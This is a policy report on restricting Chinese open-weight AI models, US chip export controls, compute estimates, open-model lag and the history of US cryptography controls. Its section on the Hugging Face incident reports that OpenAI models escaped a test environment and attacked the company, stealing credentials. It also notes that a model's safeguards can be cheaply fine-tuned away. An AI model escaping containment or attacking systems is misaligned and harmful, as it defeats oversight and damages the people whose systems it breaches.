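Other recommendations aim to give buyers an American alternative. The two chairmen asked the federal government to provide computing resources to American developers of open-weight models and to have its agencies use the resulting models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a similar bill from September, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This approach would let more people build on a strong model while changing whose model they use, so it would not narrow access to AI.

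### Why supporters want restrictions

Garbarino and Moolenaar mainly worry about dependence on Chinese models. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, they compare these models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

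Sharma accepts only part of the comparison with Huawei. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a hidden flaw in Huawei equipment for espionage, and she thinks China's power came from being the supplier that everyone had to return to. A model is easier to replace than a radio mast, and its user can keep an old copy forever. Users would depend on Chinese suppliers because they wanted the next release, and because Chinese chips, cloud services and training programmes made it hard to switch. If Sharma is right, blocking one set of weights would leave most of that dependence in place, and a better American offer would do more to reduce it.

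It is hard to tell how much American companies already depend on Chinese models. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on them. Chinese models were also the three most used in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. But Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of overall use because it has a limited range of customers and models, and its figures favour models that few other services offer. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models, which suggests that a company can count as a user of Chinese AI without depending on it much.

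Supporters of restrictions also fear hidden flaws in Chinese models. Cotton cites research in which these models wrote less secure code for American users, and points out that defence contractors use Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. This is a strong argument for keeping such models out of military software, where a single flaw could do great harm, but a much weaker one for keeping them out of an online shop's chatbot.

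The most serious concern is cyberattacks. Garbarino and Moolenaar report that in September 2026 an American developer judged Z.AI's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They add that a user can remove the Z.AI model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute, which the fine-tuning example makes plausible. They also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

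The risk of attacks was a good reason not to release the weights, but stopping Americans from downloading them now does little to prevent attacks, because an attacker in another country can ignore American law and get a copy elsewhere. A rule for American buyers can still reduce the risks of dependence and hidden flaws, even if the file remains available in other countries, because those risks fall on the people who use the model.

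### The cost to defenders

Hugging Face became the main example for opponents of a ban. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment.

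The company needed AI to reconstruct an attack on this scale. It first sent the evidence to commercial models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safety systems blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The security team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and attack data within the company.

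*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have taken one away from an American company in the middle of an attack. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a related case for keeping both open and proprietary models available so that defensive tools can spread widely. Attackers would ignore a ban that law-abiding defenders would follow.

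The incident is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run and control themselves, but weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese. A capable enough American open-weight model would have worked as well, though Axios describes powerful American alternatives as limited at best. Commercial developers could also verify security teams in advance and relax their safeguards for them. Hugging Face advised companies to choose and check a capable model before they need one, and said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The limits on government purchases that Congress has passed would not have affected Hugging Face's response, but the liability order might have.

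Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that developers from any country should have to pass tests for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control before their models can enter the American market. A model could lose its approval if later tests revealed a problem. Testing Chinese models is feasible, since the government's standards institute, NIST, has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. The rule could keep a dangerous model off the main platforms and cloud services. But anyone who had already downloaded a model that failed would still have its weights, and Moonshot and Z.AI usually release models to the public and to testers at the same time.

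## Who can train advanced models after four years of chip controls

Only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train frontier models. Cost keeps out far more organisations than export rules do. China is the main exception, because some buyers there can afford many more advanced chips than the United States lets them have.

### How many developers there are

Outsiders can't tell exactly how many developers have trained models with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because companies often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI tracks models above 10^25 FLOP, but it lists no training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in the data it publishes with its index of model capabilities.

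For some models, training compute can be roughly estimated with the 6ND formula, which multiplies six FLOP by the number of parameters used for each token and the number of training tokens. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Pretraining such a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, at about 30 trillion tokens, fewer than the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Amazon may therefore have crossed that threshold with a model it gives away. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many tokens, so probably far fewer developers have passed that level.

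Broader counts suggest that few countries train advanced models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, Caixin Global (2026) reports. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the frontier models in an Epoch AI database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

China now has many AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies. If the controls were meant to leave fewer developers to watch, they have not done so in China. They may have left each company with fewer chips, since dozens share a limited supply.

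### Kept out by price

Renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs $205 million. That is nearly half of the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, but only about 2 percent of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. A run of this size is now a modest expense for the leading companies, but it is still far beyond the budget of almost any university or start-up.

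Ownership of the chips has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that a lot of the world's compute was still not being used by the top frontier developers. A newcomer with enough money could therefore find chips to rent. That may become harder, because the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

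Export controls limit who can train frontier models only where they block a buyer who could otherwise pay. Most countries under a US arms embargo could not pay for frontier training anyway, so China is the main test of the controls. No export rule stops a university in Ohio or a start-up in Munich from training a frontier model. Removing all the controls would not help either of them, and might hurt a little, because Chinese buyers would then compete for the same chips.

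### China's computing power

Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip supplies only about half as much compute as the average chip elsewhere.

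These shares show where the chips are, not who uses them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, or between about a third and nearly five times the compute located in China at the end of 2025. The upper figure is the most the cloud companies could have spare, not a likely value, but even the lower one is too large to ignore. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

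China can also build large data centres without American chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own Ascend processors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion. The estimated capacity is about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The table uses the same working speed per H100-equivalent as the earlier example run.

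| Training run (FLOP) | Time at Horinger | Time at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 4 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 | 5 weeks | 2.5 days |
| 10^27 | 1 year | 3.5 weeks |

On paper, one Chinese site with no Nvidia chips could pass both thresholds that regulators have used, but it would struggle with a run ten times larger. The times for Horinger are optimistic, because Huawei's software is less mature and wastes more of its chips' capacity. The site also draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 for a standard H100 server, so its electricity costs more.

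### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. Huawei's output would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, only recently began making it in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI's median estimate implies that much of Huawei's 2026 output will still depend on foreign memory.

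| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of Huawei's chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory, and the stockpile of that memory should run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, in which Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

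Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. The 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei tries to compensate by linking far more chips together. Its chips look more competitive on memory speed, which matters for running models. Assuming a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

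These forecasts depend on assumptions about factories whose operators disclose little, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it.

Nvidia has nevertheless lost much of the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share fell below 60 percent as Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50 percent in May 2025, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in one quarter of 2025. Chip counts overstate the Chinese makers' share of computing power, since the average Ascend made in 2026 supplies about 0.6 H100-equivalents and the average Nvidia chip nearly four.

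### What Chinese companies say about shortage

Public statements conflict, partly because the speakers have different things to sell. In the same Geopolitechs report, an executive at Huawei, which sells Chinese chips, claims that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American curbs. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders in January as much more cautious about overtaking the United States.

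Developers' choices are better evidence. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. In another analysis, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The high prices that smugglers charge are further evidence, since nobody would pay double for an Nvidia chip if an Ascend did the job as well.

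However, training on Chinese chips is now plausible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If those processors matched the average Ascend and worked as efficiently as H100s, the cluster could do 10^25 FLOP in about ten days, so the claim is possible in terms of computing power. Getting that many chips to work together reliably is harder, as DeepSeek found.

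### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure a model's lag is to find out when the leaders first reached its score. Raschka did this for open-weight models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counting from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score to the day the weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

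Epoch AI compares countries on its own index, which combines many tests, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has come from the United States. It has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, both in general and on cyberattack skills. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on cyberattack skills in October. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private questions.

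| Comparison | Source and period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model behind best American | Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight model behind best closed | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The same, on cyberattack skills | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight model behind best closed | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
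| Best American open-weight model behind best closed | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open-weight models behind closed, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| The same, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates of the lag understate how far behind open-weight models are. The estimates also depend on which tests are chosen. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024. SemiAnalysis used a different mix of tests and concluded that open developers first matched GPT-3.5 Turbo with this model, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

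Raschka's figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily either. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. All of these lags count only released models, so the gap between the best unreleased models could be longer.

Some analysts measure the gap by the difference in scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Stanford report put the gap at 2.7 percent. These figures are easy to misread because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test. One strong release can also change them a lot. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, another Artificial Analysis index ranked it second in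 the world with 55 points, behind the leader's 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

A single index can give two estimates of how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that they were four months, or 8 points, behind in early 2026. It also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The estimates differ probably because the frontier had been rising faster than its trend, so it gained 8 points in less time.

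Across these measures, the best Chinese and open-weight models are between three and ten months behind the frontier. Chip controls have therefore not kept China from building near-frontier models, though they may have delayed it.

### A preserved lead, a failure or a spur to Chinese chipmakers

Supporters say the controls have preserved an American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and help its developers close the gap. This fits Epoch AI's forecasts that Huawei will produce only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028.

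Crediting the controls with the American lead assumes that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought far more chips and that more chips would have given them better models. The first assumption looks safe, given what they pay smugglers, but they might not have bought as many as their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Some of them belong to large, profitable groups that could have spent more, but part of the gap in computing power may still be due to a lack of money rather than export rules.

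Chinese companies have built near-frontier models despite the controls, so critics say the controls failed. This is correct if the aim was to prevent such models. But the controls had no effect only if Chinese models would have been just as far behind without them. That is hard to believe, since the companies have to redesign their software around weaker chips, though a short lag cannot disprove it.

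Others argue that the controls sped up China's own chip industry. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its complaints help Huawei improve. Epoch AI describes this as a possible feedback loop that has barely started. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power training.

This argument holds only if Chinese chipmakers would have grown more slowly in an open market. They probably would have, at least in sales, but Beijing was already supporting them before 2022 and now presses data centres to buy domestic chips. Controls on finished chips give Huawei more customers, but controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit what it can sell them. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the industry's recent growth is a poor guide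 to what it can produce without foreign parts. So far the limits on supply appear to have mattered more than the extra demand.

### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, but the earlier rule of thumb that halving a developer's compute sets it back six months shows what different guesses imply. The table subtracts each resulting delay from the seven-month average lag.

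| Compute without controls, compared with actual | Delay caused by the controls | Lag without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 1 month |
| 4 times | 12 months | China ahead by 5 months |

Plausible guesses therefore range from a small effect to one that accounts for the whole American lead. The bottom row is hard to believe. If the controls did cut China's computing power to a quarter, either its developers made up for much of the loss in other ways or computing power matters less than the rule implies.

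Chinese developers have had several ways to make up for limited access to chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it derives from the United States. The latter come from sources such as smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage and the use of American models in research. Tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know how far China would get if American companies slowed down. A developer that is four months behind a leader it can copy might take much longer to make the same progress on its own, so a short lag is weak evidence of independent strength.

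The controls changed too often to be evaluated as a single policy, and they never fully cut off the developers whose progress analysts have measured. Chinese companies could legally buy one weakened Nvidia chip or another for much of the period, and could rent better ones abroad. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule on H200s could allow up to a million to be exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the total smuggled at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or roughly 1.2 million chips if all of them were H100s.

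Epoch AI's series on Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first rules, so it can't be used to compare the years before and after the controls. Other countries without such controls aren't a good comparison group either, because they have less money, fewer engineers or less interest in building frontier models.

The effects of the controls may also be delayed. Stockpiles of chips and memory reduced their impact in the early years, and the rental rule is only weeks old. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

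### What open weights change for everyone else

An open-weight release lets people who could never train a frontier model use one that is only months old. Those who are priced out, such as universities, benefit most. Smaller models spread even further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

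Dangerous abilities spread in the same way. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

Access to a finished model is still different from the ability to make the next one. Interconnects describes open-weight models as permanently catching up. Once they can do a task, they make it much cheaper, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. The people who download open-weight models also depend on a few companies being willing to keep publishing them. On Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot and other Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights, people who rely on open-weight models would fall back by about three months, at least until another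 company published something better.

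## How the United States tried to control cryptography, 1970s to 2000

The chip controls are only four years old, so the earlier controls on cryptography are better evidence of how well such restrictions work over decades. From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, had the most to lose from that spread. Officials tried to influence what researchers published, what companies exported and how engineers designed encryption products.

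### Public-key cryptography

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a number that outsiders should not be able to guess. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient needed the same secret key, so someone had to deliver it safely beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this, called public-key cryptography. In the RSA system, which three researchers at MIT invented the next year, the recipient publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. A toy version starts with two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and their product, 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient, whose private key is 7, divides 31^7 by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private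 key, but no publicly known method can split the products used today, which usually have more than 600 digits.

Public-key calculations are slow, so computers normally use them only to agree on a key for a faster conventional cipher, which then encrypts the message. An eavesdropper can attack whichever step is weaker, and US export rules eventually limited the strength of both.

### Attempts to restrict research

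In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference with more of his group's work. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking federal laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

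Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman could legally publish, although nobody had tested in court whether a talk on cryptography could count as exporting arms. He advised against letting Hellman's two students present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman spoke in October while the students stood on stage beside him, and the government took no action.

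By then the ideas were already public. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the full technical report. The NSA had also missed an earlier chance to intervene when it reviewed and approved the government research grant that Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, used for the work. According to an internal history, his proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat.

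Patent law gave the government a stronger tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. In the spring of 1978 it sent such an order to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. Disclosure could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal.

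Reason's *Data Privacy* describes a second secrecy order, issued to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. The NSA's researchers and its communications security staff both opposed the order, according to a declassified document that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One official pointed out that Nicolai had used well-known techniques from open sources. But the branch that intercepts communications wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

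Both inventors protested publicly, and the Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. In a later report, the U.S. House of Representatives criticised the whole system as a product of wartime that operated "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". Secrecy orders can work on an inventor who is willing to keep quiet, but these failed because the inventors went to the press and at least one of the inventions relied on methods that other engineers already knew.

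Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the rules for atomic energy, but found no support in Congress or the Carter administration. Rivest and Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, had applied for funding from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds research. In 1980 the NSA objected to their proposals and suggested that they apply to the NSA instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results. The foundation funded both researchers, but it required Adleman to report results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

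The system that survived was voluntary. A nine-member group that the American Council on Education set up in 1980 rejected compulsory review of papers. Instead, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. Authors who disagreed with the agency's advice could appeal to a committee of five or ignore the advice. Davida was the group's only member to dissent. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about working systems.

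By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and resolved those concerns with the authors. Conflict was rare, but the field was tiny, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA worried that it would miss an important breakthrough. The arrangement lasted about a decade and, in Inman's account, fell apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

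### Export licences and the 40-bit limit

The government had more success with products. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that officials soon understood that they could control the deployment of cryptography even though they could not control research. (This is the same Diffie, so the account comes from a participant.)

US law treated encryption products as munitions. The State Department licensed their export, with advice from the NSA, while the Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress requested, describes how much stricter the munitions rules were.

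| | Munitions (State Department) | Dual-use goods (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before export | Required | Generally not required |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere | Officials could ignore it | Officials had to consider it |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

A munitions licence also named the final customer. This worked for tank makers, but a software company selling through several layers of dealers often did not know who its customers were.

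In 1992 the government and software companies agreed on an easier export route for mass-market programs. A program could move to the Commerce Department's list if it used one of two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security, RC2 or RC4, with a key of 40 bits (binary digits). The public-key step could use a number of at most 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. The program had to prevent users from changing either limit. To prove compliance, the program's maker encrypted test data with a key that the State Department supplied and sent back the result. The department announced these conditions in a newsletter rather than the official register of regulations, so it could alter them without asking for public comment.

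Some users could get stronger encryption. The rules exempted products intended only for banking transactions and products that only checked a user's identity without hiding content. The State Department also generally granted licences to American companies' foreign branches.

The export controls also affected Americans, although no law restricted encryption inside the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration tried to influence domestic products through export rules because most companies did not want to pay for two versions. Diffie and Landau add that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that foreign customers who saw a stronger domestic version would know theirs was inferior.

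### What key length means

Someone who knows the cipher can try every possible key until the message makes sense. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and a search finds the right one halfway through on average. If a machine tests r keys per second, then

average time = 2^(n−1) ÷ r

Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key. Going from 40 bits to 56, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), multiplies the work by 2^16, or 65,536. Going from 40 to 128 multiplies it by about 3 × 10^26. The table gives the time to try every key on three sets of equipment, assuming that testing a key takes the same time for every cipher. The first column of times relies on Diffie and Landau's estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

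| Key length | Possible keys | One PC, 1992 | 250 workstations, 1997 | DES machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 month | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 5,500 years | 82 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^25 years | 4 × 10^23 years | 10^20 years |

Members of the public soon showed how weak 40-bit keys were. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. Netscape replied that this much computing was worth about $10,000. That was a reasonable defence of using 40-bit keys to protect a single credit card number, but a poor one for using them to protect a company's plans. In January 1996 seven specialists, including Diffie and Rivest, estimated that a $400 programmable chip could find a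 40-bit key in five hours, for about 8 cents per key. A year later Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, won a contest to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using 250 idle workstations.

DES took longer to break. Volunteers with thousands of computers found a 56-bit key in June 1997, nearly five months after a public contest opened. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to design and build. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying roughly a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 the same machine, working with volunteers' computers, found a key in 22 hours. The foundation published the design as a printed book because posting the software online might have required an export licence.

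A 40-bit limit did not help the NSA much either. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If even a few percent of the world's messages had been encrypted with 40-bit keys, the NSA could not have broken all of them in time to choose which to record. Weak keys are much more useful to an agency that already knows whose messages it wants than to one searching everyone's.

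### Designing access into the product

The government also tried to shape encryption before it reached the market. IBM developed DES, which became a federal standard in 1977. Corrigan-Gibbs reports from declassified documents that the NSA asked the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56, which made a search 256 times easier than with 64. In 1979 Inman called accusations of tampering with DES to weaken it "totally false". He later acknowledged that the agency had wanted encryption strong enough to stop a business competitor but not a determined country.

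In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a more ambitious design, the Clipper chip, for encrypting telephone calls. Its 80-bit key was 16 million times harder to find by brute force than a DES key. In return, the government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement called key escrow.

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own permanent key. It split the key into two parts, neither of which revealed anything alone, and gave one part to each of two federal agencies.
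2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation.
3. Each chip sent an extra block of data along with the call. The block contained the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and the serial number.
4. Investigators with legal authority read the serial number, obtained both parts of the permanent key, and used it to recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

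In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the strong cipher while defeating the escrow. The receiving chip accepted the extra block if its 16-bit checksum was correct, and such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A user could submit random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. Investigators would then find nothing useful in the block.

The flaw was embarrassing, but Clipper's main problem was low demand. Diffie and Landau report that the standard found few takers after the government adopted it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the U.S. government held, and free alternatives did not give the government keys.

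### Software on the internet and in books

The best-known alternative was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that Philip Zimmermann wrote and released in 1991. It combined RSA with a cipher whose 128-bit keys far exceeded the export limit. Others posted it on the internet, and within days people outside the United States had copies. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why.

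Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Officials did not try to stop its publication. The export rules covered code on a disk or a website but exempted code on paper. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but made little use of that right. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected more than 6,000 printed pages to produce a legal international edition of PGP's next major version.

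The exemption for books made the rules hard to defend. A competent programmer could retype a short cipher in an afternoon, so restricting code on disk but not on paper delayed foreigners by only hours or weeks. But banning the books would have led to a constitutional challenge that the government seemed likely to lose.

### Code as speech in court

Daniel Bernstein brought the most important challenge to the export rules while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had written Snuffle, an encryption program less than four printed pages long, partly to make fun of the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions condense data in a way that is hard to reverse, and Snuffle could turn any of them into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though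 it later decided that the paper did not need one. Bernstein sued in February 1995.

Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She also held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. After the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, she reached the same conclusion about those rules in 1997. Her order to stop enforcing them against Bernstein did not take effect while the government appealed.

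In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the trial judge by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. Fletcher replied that this argument would remove all constitutional protection from code that had even the slightest function. The panel found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence on almost any national security ground and could delay indefinitely by referring a case to the president, and because courts could not review their decisions.

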